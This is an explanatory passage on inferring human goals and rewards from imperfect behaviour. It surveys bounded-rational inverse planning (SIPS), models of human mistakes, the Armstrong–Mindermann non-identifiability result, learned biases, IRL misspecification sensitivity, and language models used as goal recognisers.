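
Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the error in the planning itself. Their demonstrator searches for a route until a limited budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. During the search, the probability of examining state *s* next is proportional to

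$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c(s)+h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right),$$

where *c*(*s*) is the cost of getting to *s*, *h*(*s*, *g*) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal, and γ, which is not a discount rate here, sets how random the search is.

In the corridor, suppose the guess is the number of cells to the door, ignoring the lock. From cell 2, cell 3 has a total of 1 + 3 = 4 and cell 1 has a total of 1 + 5 = 6. With the paper's γ of 0.1, the search almost always examines cells 3, 4, 5 and 6, which all have totals of 4, and reaches the locked door before it examines cell 1. If the search stops after five states, including the starting one, the plan is to walk to the locked door. If it examines 13, it finds the full route via the key.

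One search that stopped too early, after five states, explains the whole detour. With the paper's settings, the budget averages 38 states, and the probability that it is exactly five is about 1.2%, nearly 60 times the probability of four separate slips.

The observer can't list every possible search, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed an approximate method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a set of guesses, called particles, each with a goal and a partial plan. At each new moment in the recording, SIPS extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops unlikely ones. It can also revise a guess by proposing another goal, or by replanning from around the point where the guess and the recording diverged.

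Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on a puzzle in which a player collects a gem from behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one recording, the player picks up a key, then turns back for a second. SIPS initially favoured the yellow gem but switched to the blue one, the true goal, after the player turned back. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow gem, because undoing earlier steps is fairly likely under Boltzmann noise. In another, the player wastes a key and can no longer reach the intended gem, but SIPS still identified it. Across ten recordings, SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

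The accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a recording. In the last column, Bayesian IRL received all the recordings in advance so it could focus its computation on the states they contained.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, recordings in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
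| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Bayesian IRL's scores of 33% and 5% are what guessing would achieve, because its planning calculation had not converged when it reached its computing limit. When Bayesian IRL was given the recordings in advance, it was more accurate than SIPS on every task by this point, although SIPS had been ahead on three of the four halfway through. SIPS's main advantages are therefore that it needs far less computation on large problems and interprets particular kinds of backtracking better.

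The non-optimal recordings in that test came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. On recordings of five real people, SIPS was right 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in the spelling task. Its accuracy in the spelling task fell to 43% when the simulated demonstrator estimated the remaining distance more crudely than SIPS assumes.

### Mistaken goals and slips

Young children can infer goals from failures too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Warneken and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds offered help to adults whose plans had failed. In 1995, Meltzoff reported that children of the same age who watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart often pulled it apart themselves, instead of copying the failure. These studies don't show that children infer the goal by simulating a search.

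*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared an extended version of SIPS with adults' judgements. In the model, the demonstrator can temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and can occasionally take an unintended action. The model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the gem puzzle (18 people, 16 recordings) and 0.86 in the spelling task (27 people). Both correlations were higher than those for a Boltzmann model or for versions with one kind of mistake removed.

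Some recordings show where the Boltzmann model goes wrong. When a player used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, people recognised that the player wanted that gem, although it was now out of reach. The Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, which the player could reach without any keys. When someone spelled "paer", the model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does.

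But simpler models did slightly better on some recordings. In the gem puzzle, models that included only random slips fitted judgements of brief false steps better. In the spelling task, the Boltzmann model also performed well on short-sighted plans, probably because the demonstrator had to undo only one or two moves. Detailed models of planning therefore matter most when one error leads to a long detour or an irreversible failure.

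With the right model, errors can reveal more than perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with two possible rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows they are an optimist can infer which one they prefer.

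### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer the errors as well as the objective. They represent a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so it only has to split the behaviour into *p* and *R*.

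Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward function. They show that three useless explanations are among the simplest. For the person who forgets the key, these would be:

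- The person wants nothing and would walk this route whatever they wanted.
- The person enjoys each of the steps they take and thinks only about the next one.
- The person dislikes each of those steps and always chooses the worst next step.

Each explanation is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain. The sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the person hates an open door and is as bad at avoiding it as they seemed good at opening it. This reversal only requires a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

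These results require a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. A contrived language could give the sensible explanation a one-character name and make it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones. They argue that it has to specify human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its reversed version.

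Some replies propose a different measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that also counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem if the planner can inspect the program that calculates the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three useless explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect others to replace them.

Another reply is to examine the demonstrator's reasoning. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and be using the cards to judge who will win, or she may want him to win and be judging by how confident he looks. Her action is the same either way, but the steps of her reasoning would show which explanation is right. However, the observer would still need to know what the parts of her reasoning represent.

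This problem is different from the usual ambiguity of IRL. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the planner is known, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping. Watching people in different environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that what the observer learns will transfer if the environments vary enough, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. But variety does not necessarily help when the planner is unknown, because the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour in every environment.

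Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can understand each other only because they share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Near-optimality is one such assumption, and steady progress can be another. For example, the reversed reward gives +1 for each step on the direct path through the corridor, so the value of completing the path falls from 8 to 0. An observer who assumes steady progress would reject that reward.

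### Learning the errors from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they added one of two others. Either the observer knows the true rewards in some tasks, or the person is close to optimal, in which case the learned planner starts as an optimal one and then adapts.

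They tested this on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged probabilities. Each type came in two versions, with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred objective, as a percentage of the maximum. Scores here are averaged over the types.

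| Observer's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Optimal, neural planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Boltzmann, neural planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned, without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows how much the extra assumption matters. Without it, the inferred objectives were almost worthless.

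Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the errors is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. But in their full results the learned planners did better on average, because the exact planner did badly with most of the noisy demonstrators.

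*Supervised Reward Inference* leaves out the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. It does nearly as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The paper also proves that, with enough data, the method makes the best inference the behaviour allows, provided new demonstrations come from the same mixture of people, goals and errors as the training examples. For example, suppose that for every person in the training data who walked to a locked door because they liked it, ten did so because they had forgotten the key. The method would learn those odds, but it could not detect whether they were different for the next group of people.

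### When the model is slightly wrong

Any practical model of human error will be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model are harmless, assuming finitely many states and actions and unlimited data. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, no deviation from optimality is harmless. If the observer assumes Boltzmann choice, the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the demonstrator has to be Boltzmann-rational, although the observer can be wrong about how noisy the demonstrator's choices are.

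The condition about the best action is harder to meet than it seems. Suppose someone forgets the key on one attempt in ten and otherwise takes the direct path. In cell 2 without the key, they go left 10 times out of 11, so the best action is also the most common. But they visit cells 3, 4 and 5 without the key only on the attempt when they forget it, and they pass through each cell once in each direction. A Boltzmann observer would infer that both directions are equally good there. A robot that starts in cell 2 without the key would still go left, but one that starts in cell 4 might not.

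In that paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount rate would have only a slight effect. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. If the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is wrong about how actions affect the environment.

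For example, an observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.98 can't distinguish a reward from a version with potential-based shaping at that rate, and may infer either one. If the shaping gives one state a potential of 1,000 and the demonstrator's true rate is 0.99, the shaping no longer cancels out, and the shaped version adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for entering that state.

The theorem requires that actions have some effect and that shaping the reward at the assumed model's own discount rate doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts. The standard models meet the second condition. The result is also a worst case over every possible reward, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem may disappear if the observer can rule out some rewards in advance. In the corridor, if the penalty per step is known and only the bonus for visiting the locked door is unknown, the bonus needed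 to justify the detour falls from 8 to about 7.3 when the discount rate changes from 1 to 0.99.

They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour, so a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, with β = 1, someone who values an option at 0.001 chooses it over an alternative worth 0 about 50.03% of the time, and someone who values it at −0.001 chooses it about 49.97% of the time. The distance measure ignores the size of rewards, so it treats confusing these two people as the largest possible error, although neither of them would care much. Skalse and Abate's results are good reasons to check an inferred objective before relying on it, but they don't show that typical errors are large.

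### Language models as observers

Large language models have absorbed a lot of human writing about why people do things, so they might supply some of the assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by giving them part of a sequence of actions and a list of possible goals. It compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a particular goal must take. That method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have occurred. The score can't fall as the observer sees more actions, so the method includes a form of the steady-progress assumption.

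Across four planning domains, the landmark method's average accuracy rose from 45% with a tenth of the actions visible to 99% with all of them. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, rose from 67% to 97%. Its lead at a tenth is partly due to the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those tied for most likely. GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average at that point, and the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, rose from 47% to 79%, while the older GPT-4o stayed at about 45%. Gusmão and colleagues excluded incorrect actions, so these results don't measure how well the models recognise a goal from a demonstration that contains mistakes.

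*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the language model a narrower role. The model proposes possible preferences and estimates how likely each action is under each one, and a separate calculation updates the probability of each preference as actions occur. In one example, the system infers someone's taste in food from the dishes they choose and what else was available. Such a system could propose that someone forgot the key even if nobody had programmed in that error. It would still depend on the language model's estimate of how often people forget keys compared with how often they want to visit a locked door for its own sake.
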